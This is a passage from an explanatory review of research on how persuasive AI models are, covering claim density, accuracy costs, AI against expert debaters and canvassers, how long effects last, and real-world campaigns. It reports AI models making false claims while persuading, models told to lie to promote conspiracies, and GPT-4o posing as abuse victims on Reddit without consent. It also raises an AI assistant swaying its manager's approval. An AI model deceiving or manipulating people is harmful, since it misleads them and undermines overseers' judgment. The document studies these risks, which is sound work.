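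Using facts and evidence was the most persuasive strategy, and the next best added 1.37 percentage points to the effect of the basic instructions. Appealing to moral values and drawing out the listener's views did worse than those instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that such strategies may work better when people use them, because listeners may not believe that an AI system empathises with them.

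Readers of political messages have noticed a similar difference. According to Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, participants who did not know who wrote each message credited the human-written ones with good stories and personal experience, and the AI-written ones with logical reasoning and clear facts.

### Claim density

To find out why facts worked, the researchers measured claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. "The firm paid forty bills late last year" is one such claim, while "automatic payment is sensible" is not. GPT-4o found 466,769 claims in about 91,000 conversations, and its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers.

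Strategies that produced more claims were more persuasive, and each additional claim was associated with an increase of about 0.30 percentage points in persuasive effect. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise. The number of claims per conversation explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all combinations of model, training and instructions, and 75% among models that companies had post-trained.

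This is good evidence that making more claims persuades people, but not proof. The researchers randomly assigned the instructions, not the claims, and a model told to use evidence may also sound more confident or organise its case better. The number of claims also explains little of the reward model's effect. The reward model added only 1.15 claims per conversation to the open models, which at 0.30 pp each would account for about 0.35 pp of the 2.32 pp increase in their persuasive effect. It must have selected for something else as well, perhaps better claims.

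The same pattern appeared in the 2026 study of human experts. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, claim density explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect and predicted it better than word count did. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI systems write as slowly and briefly as people, the systems made fewer claims and were less persuasive.

They offer three possible explanations. Each claim may persuade a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to the listener, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case. In the last case, the listener isn't really weighing the reasons, and a persuader could exploit that by listing many weak ones.

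Claim density seems to matter much less for getting people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask people to sign real petitions. Telling the models to give information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of strategies. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, how much participants felt they had learned correlated strongly with changes in opinion (0.87) but not with signing (−0.15).

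Across the same 15 combinations, the effects on opinion and on signing were uncorrelated, though with so few combinations a moderate correlation could easily go undetected. But opinions also changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. Approving an AI system's plan is an action, like signing, so a model's ability to change opinions may be a poor guide to how often it would win approval.

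### The cost in accuracy

Most of what the models in the *Science* study said was true. A second AI system with access to web search rated 81% of the claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. But most of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate:

| What changed | Persuasive effect | Share of claims that were accurate |
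|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o | +3.50 pp | −12.53 points |
| Reward model (open models) | +2.32 pp | −2.22 points |
| Imitating successful conversations (open models) | +0.26 pp (possibly chance) | +4.89 points |

Instructions to use facts also lowered accuracy, from 78% to 62% for the March 2025 GPT-4o. More advanced models weren't reliably more accurate. In one experiment, GPT-4.5 made inaccurate claims more than 30% of the time, about 13 percentage points more often than the much older GPT-3.5.

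In the most persuasive conversations, the models made 22.5 claims on average and 30% of them were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% overall. A listener would therefore hear about seven false claims instead of one, but also about sixteen true ones instead of five. The fact-checking system judged each claim separately, so these figures would not reflect a true but one-sided argument, such as the one for automatic payment that leaves out the fraudulent bills.

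Hackenburg and colleagues think the false claims were more a by-product than a reason the models persuaded people. Once they accounted for the total number of claims, conversations with more false ones were no more persuasive. They also told one model, Llama-3.1-405B, to make up information, and it became no more persuasive. But that instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the second test is weak evidence about a model that lies often and well.

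*How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the British government's AI Security Institute, gives a possible reason for the by-product. A model that keeps adding facts may eventually run out of reliable ones and start using weaker material. Several of the researchers work at the institute.

False claims can do harm even if they persuade no better than true ones. In the 2026 study, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants could hardly tell when claims were false. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

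Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, where models that were allowed to lie argued for or against conspiracy theories. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and participants trusted AI more after a model had argued for a conspiracy. But the truth had some advantages. Large changes in belief were more common when models argued against a conspiracy, and a later correction could undo the effect of arguing for one.

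### Arguing back less

Persuasion also depends on how much the listener resists. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and Jung in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to a chatbot and others to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies and always argued against the participant's first opinion. Those who believed they were talking to a chatbot argued back less, and the model persuaded them more.

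The reason seems to be that people see little point in trying to convince a machine. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than people, and many said it couldn't really hold an opinion or its position was fixed in advance. Tomaino argues that people who don't expect to change the other side's mind put less effort into defending their own view, which leaves them more open to the opposing one.

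Tormala and Lu found a similar effect but explain it differently. In their work, as described by Stanford GSB, people were more receptive to opposing messages when told that AI had written them. These people thought AI was better informed than a person, less biased and less intent on persuading them. However, *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025) reports on a study in which a chatbot changed people's beliefs about equally whether or not they recognised it as AI. The results may differ because people defend their views on exercise for the pleasure of arguing, but care more about the evidence when the subject is a conspiracy theory.

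The length and speed of a model's replies might help explain why some models are more persuasive than others. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages leave people less opportunity to question each claim. They expected opinion changes produced this way to fade faster than those produced by human persuaders, but found no sign of it. The idea is hard to test separately from claim density, because longer replies usually contain more claims. People may argue less with AI than with humans, but this would help every model equally, so it can't explain differences between models.

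## Can AI out-persuade expert humans?

Until 2026, most of the evidence suggested that language models persuaded about as well as people did. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no difference between models and humans (0.02 standard deviations). But the results varied more than chance would explain, so models were probably more persuasive than humans in some settings and less persuasive in others. Five of the twelve comparisons also used older models, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven tested a single written message instead of a conversation. In one of the newer studies, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet and paid online workers tried to steer people's answers in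 a quiz. The model did better than the workers, both when it argued for right answers and when it argued for wrong ones.

### Debaters, canvassers and tournament winners

In a 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues tested AI against much stronger persuaders than online workers. They gave these people time to prepare and paid them more if they did well. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they ran four experiments with 6,923 persuadees and 18,978 conversations. They instructed the AI systems, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to rely on facts and evidence. In the first three experiments, everyone argued for positions on the same ten British policy issues, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age. The debaters had chosen these as the ones they expected to argue most persuasively.

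| Human persuaders | Pay and prizes | Preparation | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | £12 an hour, £10 extra for the top tenth | None | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| 87 tournament winners | £24 an hour, prizes up to £1,000, about £8 per conversation | 4 days' notice, 3 hours of practice | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, the same prizes, about £8.50 per conversation | 3 weeks' notice, 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
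| 43 of these debaters after coaching | £30 an hour, the same prizes, about £10 per conversation | 8 more paid hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour, the same prizes | A week's notice | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |

Persuaders' pay depended on how their effect compared with the AI's, and one who matched the AI would have earned £15 per conversation.

To find the tournament winners, the researchers had 1,154 online workers compete in four rounds over three weeks and kept roughly the best tenth. These winners were about 50% more persuasive than random laypeople. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions, but they beat the tournament winners by only about one point.

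The canvassers had each held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, yet they did slightly worse than the tournament winners. They do not usually type to strangers, and much of their skill may be lost without a voice or a face. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people might do better when speaking or in person, though they also cite research in which political messages on video were only a little more persuasive than text. They add that AI's lead over strangers may not extend to people the listener already knows and trusts.

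Averages could hide a few exceptionally persuasive people, so the researchers also estimated each person's effect separately. This gave 318 estimates for the first two experiments, with two for each coached debater. The highest was 9.9 pp, against 13.9 pp for AI. The method pulls extreme scores towards the group average because someone with 20 conversations can easily score high by luck, but this could also hide a person who really was exceptional. Without the adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were above the AI's by a margin that would normally count as significant. If everyone had been exactly as persuasive as the AI, luck alone would have produced about 16 such estimates.

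AI's lead was larger among people who initially disagreed with the position. It was 8.7 pp for someone a quarter of the way up the range of initial ratings and 3.7 pp for someone three quarters of the way up. It was also somewhat larger among people who knew little about the issue (7.0 pp) than among those who knew more (5.4 pp). Knowledge therefore reduced AI's lead only slightly, although even a well-informed survey participant knows far less about pensions than a manager knows about the firm's bills.

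### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

In board games, people have improved by studying the programs that beat them. To see whether the debaters could do the same, the researchers built a tool that let them chat with the AI and read its instructions. It also showed their past conversations, how much each one had changed the listener's view, and what the AI would have written in their place at any point.

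After eight hours with the tool, the debaters wrote messages that were 19% longer and made about 1.6 more fact-checkable claims per conversation, an increase of 54%. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 pp, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may have had no effect. More practice might have helped, but it would not let a person write as fast as a language model. In the first experiment, a debater's reply averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds, while the AI's replies averaged 294 words and began in less than a second.

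The researchers therefore tested whether AI would still win if it had the same throughput, the rate at which a persuader produces text. They delayed its replies by about 92 seconds and told it to write about 51 words at a time. The models did not follow the length instruction reliably, so the researchers changed the requested length each day to bring the overall average to the right level:

requested length = (*E* − *p* × *M*) ÷ (1 − *p*)

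*E* is the target average, *M* is the model's average so far, and *p* is the share of planned conversations already finished. If the target is 51 words and a model has averaged 60 over the first quarter of its conversations, the next request would be for (51 − 0.25 × 60) ÷ 0.75 = 48 words.

With these limits, the AI's persuasive effect fell by about 30%, and its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 percentage points to 0.0, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. In a comparison across the experiments, it was still about twice as persuasive as a random layperson, so speed and length explain its advantage over the best debaters but not all of its advantage over ordinary people.

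Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to the AI giving less information. The slowed AI made about 12 fact-checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The people it tried to persuade rated its arguments and how much they had learned about 12 points lower each. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how enjoyable it was fell by roughly half as much.

Slowing the AI may have made listeners resist more, as well as giving them fewer facts, which could explain part of the loss. Nobody told the participants whether they were talking to a machine, but getting 294 words in under a second is a strong hint, and the slowed AI seemed 7.5 points more human to them. Tomaino found that people argue back less when they think they are talking to AI. An experiment could separate the two effects by telling all participants truthfully what they were talking to.

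The test also changed speed and length together, so we can't say which mattered more. And the AI still had instructions to provide facts, which researchers had found to work best when replies could be long. A different strategy might work better in 51 words, so AI may be more persuasive in short messages than the tie suggests.

### Is volume a persuasive skill?

The AI's faster typing may have helped it win, and some rules of the experiment favoured it. The researchers disabled copying and pasting for everyone, to keep AI-generated text out of the human persuaders' messages, and people couldn't start typing while they waited for a reply. Outside the laboratory, a campaigner can prepare evidence in advance and paste in the paragraph that fits.

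The debaters also seem to have been more persuasive per claim. After coaching, they made 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies a total of roughly four or five. They tied with a slowed AI that made about 12. Either the debaters chose better claims, or they persuaded people partly in ways that a count of claims doesn't capture. If skill means the effect of each sentence, the experiment gives no reason to think that AI is more skilled than the best debaters.

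But length helps only if the persuader has enough relevant things to say. Writing 294 relevant words about the pension age in reply to whatever the listener just said requires knowing a lot about pensions and immediately finding the part that applies. Competitive debaters train for years to produce evidence quickly, and nobody calls it unfair when they win that way. It therefore makes little sense to exclude speed when judging an AI's persuasive skill.

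The size of AI's lead probably depends on the medium. The debaters typed about 34 words a minute, while people commonly speak at around 150. In a spoken conversation, both sides would have to talk at a speed the listener could follow, which would remove most of the AI's advantage in volume. If the AI leads debaters because it produces more words in the same time, that lead should shrink or vanish in speech. In writing, the AI keeps its advantage. A manager who emails an AI system to ask why it wants to pay bills without a signature will get a long answer immediately, and another to each follow-up question.

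### Raising money for charity

The fourth experiment tested whether AI also outperforms human experts at getting people to act. Fact-heavy conversations had done poorly at winning signatures for petitions, which gave reason to doubt that it would. This time, Hackenburg and colleagues chose a task that suited the human experts. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023, and again paid them £140 an hour. They compared the canvassers with Claude Opus 4.6, which they instructed to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves. After about ten minutes of conversation, each participant decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity.

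On average, people who talked to the AI gave 14.7 pence more than those who talked to a canvasser. The first version of the paper, from June 2026, reported a difference of 10.8 pence and described the AI as nearly three times as effective, because it had raised donations by 17.2 pence and the canvassers by 6.4. This ratio is much less certain than the difference. The interval for the canvassers' effect ran from 0.0 to 12.8 pence, and when the number we divide by is close to zero, a small change in it changes the ratio greatly.

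Linch thinks the "three times" figure substantially overstates the result because the sums were small, and AppcoUK's record supports this objection. Its donors gave an average of about £36.50, more than 36 times the most anyone could give in the experiment, and they gave their own money rather than a bonus they had just received. People may give 40 pence because they enjoyed a conversation or don't want to seem mean. Persuading someone to give £36.50 probably requires more trust, and winning trust may be what professional canvassers do best.

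The experiment gives some evidence that AI can do more than recite facts. Afterwards, participants rated their partners on seven ways of encouraging donations, such as helping them form a plan to give and building from a small commitment to a larger one. The AI scored higher than the canvassers on all seven, although its instructions covered only one. But these are participants' impressions, and someone who has just decided to donate may remember the conversation more favourably. The experiment did not include a slowed AI, so we also don't know how much of the AI's fundraising lead came from throughput.

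### Good news for human reason?

Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026) quotes Tom Stafford, a psychologist at the University of Sheffield, who says that persuasion by facts is "good news for human reasonableness, not bad". If an AI has to produce evidence to persuade people, it can't talk them into just anything, because reality limits what evidence it can find. An AI that persuades this way might even leave people better informed.

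Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, had made a similar argument about the studies of 2025. People have always been able to fill books with lies, but readers learned which books to trust, so authors could not persuade them of whatever they liked. Models that mislead people should lose their trust in the same way. Stafford also expects that most people who hear a persuasive case for one side will soon hear a case for the other, especially in an election.

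This argument depends on people noticing when the facts are wrong. Participants in the 2026 study could hardly do this, even though the AI systems varied widely in accuracy, with some more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others far less accurate. A persuader therefore needs statements that sound like evidence, which are much less limited by the facts than true statements are.

In the 2026 experiments by Costello and colleagues, models that were free to lie were as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at arguing against them. When the researchers told the models to provide only accurate information, they became much worse at promoting conspiracies. Stafford is therefore right that facts limit what an honest persuader can achieve, but they limit a dishonest one much less.

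Distrust did not correct the problem within a single conversation either. People even rated the models that promoted a conspiracy as more informative than those that argued against one. Readers did learn to distrust bad books, but they had years to do it, along with reviews and rival books. In Stafford's favour, participants did not readily pass on what the misleading models had told them. When Costello and colleagues asked people to write mock social media posts, the posts improved greatly after conversations that argued against a conspiracy but changed little after conversations that promoted one.

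People also may not always hear the other side, though Stafford expects them to. In an election, an opponent has a strong incentive to supply the facts that a one-sided case leaves out. But the manager deciding about the bills may not hear from an opponent, because the only other party who knows the details is the AI system making the proposal.

### How long the change lasts

How much AI persuasion matters depends partly on how long it lasts. In the earlier study of 19 models, between 36% and 42% of the persuasive effect remained after one month. In their study of expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues invited everyone who had taken part to rate the same policies again in September 2026, a median of ten months after the conversations in the first two experiments. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp, about 15% of the original.

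Together, these figures suggest that opinions drift back quickly at first and then much more slowly. If 40% of the effect remained after each month, a shift of 12.9 points would shrink to about a thousandth of a point in ten months, but nearly two points remained. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and issues. The people who answered the later survey may also differ from those who did not, and the researchers registered a plan in advance for the main experiments but not for this survey.

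The human persuaders' effects faded too. If people and AI both keep about 15% of their effect after ten months, AI's lead of 4.6 percentage points over the debaters would shrink to about 0.7 points. Detecting a difference that small would require a very large experiment, and it would matter only to someone persuading a great many people.

Studies of conspiracy beliefs have found more durable effects. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo talked with 2,190 people about a conspiracy theory they believed and answered with evidence tailored to them. Their belief fell by about 20%, and the effect remained two months later. The Anti-Defamation League supported a related study, described in its *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, in which conversations with a chatbot also produced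 a lasting reduction in belief.

*Science* has since attached an editorial expression of concern to the 2024 paper. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that problems with the public dataset made some of the reported values hard to reproduce, and that the published analysis did not screen participants the way the paper described. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the original researchers found the inconsistencies and say their findings hold in a new analysis. *Science* has not retracted the paper, but the paper's exact figures are now less certain.

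Beliefs about conspiracies may stay changed for longer than opinions about policy because people hear fewer new arguments for their old view. Someone who gives up a conspiracy theory because an AI answered their specific evidence has lost their reasons for believing it and may not come across new ones, but someone whom an AI persuades to support a higher pension age will keep hearing from friends, newspapers and politicians who oppose it. Stafford similarly expects that whatever led people to their original views will reassert itself after they stop talking to the model. Timing could also explain part of the gap, since one follow-up came after two months and the other after ten.

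Durability matters much less for a decision that someone makes only once. The manager only has to agree on the day the AI system asks, and the firm may go on paying bills automatically long after the manager has forgotten the reasons for agreeing. Similarly, in the charity experiment, Save the Children kept the money from the first round of donations, even if the persuasion faded. When the researchers gave participants another £1 about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect any effect of the earlier conversations on how much participants donated.

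## Does the advantage carry over from experiments to the world?

Everyone in a persuasion experiment has already agreed to take part. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) calls this "easy-mode persuasion". Participants volunteer their attention for a long, dense conversation and treat the AI as a trustworthy source, while a political canvasser first has to stop people from shutting the door. Every campaign and intelligence agency can now use these AI systems. Tadepalli reasons that if the systems worked as well in ordinary life as in experiments, we should see the results in elections and on social media, but there is hardly any sign of them.

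Simon (2026), who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, made a similar case two months earlier in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*. Simon accepts the experimental results but calls persuasiveness the "easy" part, and says that getting someone's attention is difficult and shifting a view they already hold is harder still.

Tadepalli also suggests that people willing to join an experiment probably don't hold their beliefs very strongly. This is doubtful for the studies by Hackenburg and colleagues, whose participants signed up for paid surveys and did not choose the subject. But attention could be a serious obstacle even if participants' beliefs are as firm as anyone's.

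### Advertising in the 2026 midterms

Tadepalli's first example is the US midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 election cycle (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). Republican-affiliated groups produced 90% of the ads, but Republicans lost heavily. (Tadepalli mistakenly applies the 90% to the spending.)

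AI-generated political ads did not sway voters, according to *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026). Republican strategists said that campaigns were still learning how to use AI. James Talarico, a Democrat who was among the candidates shown most often in deepfakes (realistic fabricated videos of real people), won his Senate race in Texas.

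However, AI-made ads were a small part of the campaign. Total spending on political ads had passed $7 billion by late October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026), so the AI-made ads that researchers had identified accounted for less than 3% of that. Even if each one worked twice as well as an ordinary ad, the extra effect would be hard to detect among everything else voters saw.

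The true share was probably higher. Wesleyan Media Project researchers find AI-made ads by following news reports, searching for disclaimers and looking for visual signs of AI, and they consider their total an undercount (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). More than 70% of AI campaign videos had no disclaimer, according to Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026). The researchers could easily miss a convincing video without one.

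A larger problem is that these ads did not test the ability the experiments measured. The researchers counted ads made or enhanced with AI tools, but a human strategist may still have chosen the message, written the script and picked the audience. Viewers also couldn't raise an objection and get an answer. If the ads failed, we learn something about AI-made video but little about AI in conversation.

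Tadepalli finds the polls more compelling. If AI messages had won voters over late in the campaign, the party that used them most should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

But polls include any persuasion that has already happened. By early September, the Wesleyan Media Project had identified AI-made ads with almost $80 million in spending, over 40% of the eventual total. October polls would have included any lasting effect of those ads. Polls can also miss for many other reasons, such as who answers them and who votes. Suppose the ads had gained Republicans half a point. Without them, the polls would have missed by four and a half points instead of four, and nobody could detect that effect from the result alone.

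Rival campaigns also respond to each other. A party that sees its opponent gaining in a district can spend more there, which may hide the gain in the final count. Nearly all AI-made ads in 2026 came from one side, so they could not have cancelled one another out, but Democrats had plenty of ordinary ads to answer them with.

The midterms are evidence against the most dramatic forecasts. If a party could have gained ten points in the final weeks by buying AI-made ads, a four-point error in the other direction would be very hard to explain.

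### Chatbots that text voters

Some campaigns also used AI in conversation, which is closer to what the experiments tested. The start-up Convos and its competitors sell chatbots that answer voters' questions by text message. In Campaigns and Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*, a Convos founder complained that ordinary campaign texts tend to be a block of information followed by a link.

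Few voters reply when an AI chatbot contacts them. Tadepalli cites a campaign in which 1.7% of the targeted voters did. In Wisconsin, a group supporting Chris Taylor, a liberal candidate for the state's Supreme Court, texted more than 1.1 million undecided voters, and just over 10,000 (about 0.9%) replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in *Science*, reports that only 73 of 8,000 people, also about 0.9%, were willing to talk about politics with an AI.

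A partner at Vector Political gave a much higher rate in NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, saying that 5% to 10% of people respond. He also said the company had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one conversation for every hundred texts. Both could be true if each voter received several texts, though a company selling the service has reason to quote the higher number.

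According to Tadepalli, only 10% to 20% of the people who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. NPR gives the same range for people who exchanged at least ten texts with Vector's chatbots, which might take only a few minutes. If 1.7% of voters reply and 15% of those talk at length, a campaign that texts 10,000 people gets 170 replies and about 25 long conversations.

Most voters never saw the AI's arguments, so weak arguments don't explain these low rates. A Republican strategist told NPR that a human almost always writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over only when someone answers. Texting also has problems as a medium. One woman in Cleveland said she gets up to five political texts a day and can't tell who is sending them. Jessica Alter, whose organisation helps Democrats with digital campaigning, said that texting worked until campaigns overused it, and that AI shouldn't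 be used to "rescue channels that people already hate".

Still, a persuader has to reach people first, and these campaigns give no evidence that AI does this better than humans. An AI could write the first message too, but it would arrive among the same five texts a day.

The reply rates also don't show whether the people who talked to a chatbot changed their minds. Other things could have decided both elections, so Taylor's easy win isn't good evidence that chatbots work, just as the Republican defeat isn't good evidence that AI-made ads don't. A campaign could measure the effect of its chatbot by texting a random half of the voters on its list and then surveying both halves, including the people who never replied.

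Some campaigns used chatbots mainly for purposes other than persuasion. In CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia, said his team used them to help people feel heard. Other campaigns use the replies to learn what voters want.

The technology was also new and not yet widely used. Convos had worked with ten campaigns in its first year and was aiming for more than 100 in 2026. Some competitors avoid it because a chatbot could do serious damage by inventing facts or saying something offensive in a candidate's name.

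### Influence operations

Foreign governments may have fewer such worries. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on covert operations from Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. According to Tadepalli, the first report described five operations, and none scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which rates how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Many of the operations used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

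This supports the argument about attention, since even determined and unscrupulous operators failed to find an audience. It is weaker evidence about persuasion, because an operation that nobody reads gets a low score even if its arguments are good. The operations in the first report also used models from 2024 or earlier. OpenAI can only report the operations it detects, which are probably the clumsier ones, and it can't detect an operator who downloads an open model and runs it privately.

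The same problem affects Tadepalli's impression of social media. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that the chipmaker Nvidia should be allowed to sell to China. Tadepalli doubts that an unknown account posting a typical chatbot one-liner has ever changed anyone's mind. That may be true of accounts people recognise as bots, but people can't judge the effect of bots they mistake for humans.

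### When people do listen

Researchers at the University of Zurich had GPT-4o post replies on Reddit's ChangeMyView forum without telling the users. According to Linch, the AI's accounts ranked at the 98th percentile of real users at changing people's minds, compared with about the 78th in OpenAI's own test of the same model.

The accounts used false identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The users had not consented to take part in an experiment, and some may have replied to what they thought was a real victim's description of abuse. The researchers abandoned the study after a public backlash.

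Linch argues that the lies make the result more realistic, since anyone using AI for illegitimate persuasion would probably lie too. This is a fair point, and ethical experiments can't provide this kind of evidence. The experiment also avoided some weaknesses of laboratory studies, because nobody paid the users for their attention and they had no reason to please a researcher.

But the experiment had no control group, so we can't know how many people changed their minds because of the AI. Some might have done so anyway after reading the other replies. People on the forum choose which posts to answer, so if the AI's accounts answered easier ones, they would rank higher against human users without being more persuasive. The AI's percentile also depends on whom it is compared with, and many forum users presumably write a quick reply and move on.

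The forum also removed the obstacle that Tadepalli and Simon consider most important, which is getting people's attention. People go to ChangeMyView to read arguments against their own opinions, so the AI didn't have to win them over to reading. The experiment shows that AI can do well with unpaid strangers who want to argue, but it didn't test whether AI can interest people who don't.

In a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, Lin and colleagues tested AI on a harder subject, national elections. They randomly assigned people in the United States, Canada and Poland to talk to an AI that supported one of the leading candidates in their country. The conversations changed people's preferences more than traditional video ads do. Simon notes that relevant facts and evidence persuaded them, as in the studies of policy issues. Futurism's *Based Voters* reports that about one in 25 voters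 changed their minds, and that false information worked as well as true information.

These results are good evidence that AI can change opinions people care about. Voters in a national election have usually heard a lot about the candidates, and a few percent of them could decide a close race. But the participants had agreed to talk to an AI, and they reported a preference rather than casting a vote.

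The comparison with ads is also less favourable to AI than it looks. Suppose a conversation is five times as persuasive as an ad, but only one person in a hundred agrees to talk. If everyone sent the ad watches it, the ad has 20 times as much effect per person contacted.

### Which factor limits AI's influence?

The number of people a persuader influences depends on four factors:

people influenced = reach × willingness × effect × persistence

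Reach is the number of people the persuader contacts, and willingness is the share of them who engage. Effect is the share of conversations that change someone's mind, and persistence is the share of those changes that last until they matter.

The first column below uses the Wisconsin reply rate, the one-in-25 figure from the election study, and a persistence of 40%, roughly the share of the effect that remained after a month in the study of 19 models. The second column is for a hypothetical AI assistant that people already use. Its values are illustrative, except for persistence, which is also 40%. The assistant persuades fewer people per conversation because it mostly answers questions instead of campaigning.

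| | Campaign texts | Everyday assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | 1.1 million | 10 million |
| Willingness | 0.9% | 20% |
| Effect | 4% | 1% |
| Persistence | 40% | 40% |
| People influenced | about 160 | 8,000 |

The text campaign would change the outcome of an election only if the vote were extremely close. Doubling any one of the four factors would double the result, so the bottleneck is the factor that could rise the most. For the texts, persistence could rise at most 2.5-fold and effect at most 25-fold, but willingness could rise more than a hundredfold.

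A campaign that texts strangers would gain more from a higher reply rate than from more skilful argument. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI shifted opinions by 12.9 points and elite debaters by 8.3, so replacing an elite debater with an AI would multiply the campaign's effect by about 1.6. Raising the reply rate from Wisconsin's 0.9% to the 1.7% that Tadepalli cites would multiply it by about 1.9.

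AI can still help such a campaign by making conversations cheaper. Ten thousand conversations of 14 minutes each would take human persuaders about 2,300 hours. But the campaign would still have to pay to find people willing to talk. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, with this expense included, AI would cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. For the same money, a campaign could persuade between a third more and twice as many voters, which is a real advantage but not enough to transform campaigning.

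The calculation treats the four factors as independent, and they probably aren't. People who answer a political text may already support the candidate, which leaves little to change, or they may be unusually undecided and easy to persuade. An opponent can also run a chatbot, and then only the difference between the two campaigns affects the election.

In this example, the everyday assistant influences 50 times as many people, although each conversation is a quarter as persuasive. Most of the difference comes from people's willingness to talk, because the assistant's users start the conversations themselves. David Rand, who worked on the *Nature* study, told reporters that AI companies could meaningfully change people's minds if they set up their models to favour one side. Huxiu warns that small effects could add up to great power if people come to use AI for their searches, shopping and political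 news, but adds that people have often overestimated the influence of new media. An AI office assistant that proposes a plan to its manager also has an audience already.

### Better than professionals?

Linch places real-world AI persuasion between the median human and the median professional. The experiments suggest the upper end of this range or higher, and Linch thinks that neither they nor real uses have shown everything the latest models can do. But the experiments were contrived, and with some notable exceptions, AI persuasion seems much rarer and less consequential in the world than one would expect if AI matched professionals. Linch gives this overall impression more weight than the experiments, with moderate uncertainty.

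A lack of visible results is good evidence that AI is weak at persuasion only if many people have seriously tried to persuade with it. By late 2026, few had. Political campaigns had used AI to make ads, and some had tried chatbots on voters who were tired of political texts. The best-documented influence operations had relied on much older models.

Linch's estimate is easier to defend because it covers far more than winning an argument. A charity canvasser normally has to interest a stranger before asking for money, but the fundraising experiment did this for both the canvassers and the AI. AI has therefore not yet shown that it can do a professional persuader's whole job. For someone who already consults an AI every day, the experiments are probably a better guide than the elections.

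## Do the best human persuaders mark the limit?

The best human persuaders no longer mark the limit in text conversations with strangers, where AI systems have outdone every group of experts that researchers set against them. But much of the persuasion that matters happens in long working relationships, negotiations and political careers, where AI has achieved much less. Nobody has measured how much more persuasive than the best humans an AI could be in those settings, so both sides of the debate rely mostly on theory and analogy.

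### The bell-curve argument

In his 2025 essay on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argued that the best humans are probably nowhere near the limit. The argument has four steps:

1. Charisma is an ordinary skill. Some people have more of it, probably because they learn more from each social interaction, and a superintelligent AI could do the same.
2. It varies along a bell curve. Most people are near the middle, and Bill Clinton is far out at one end, as Usain Bolt is for running.
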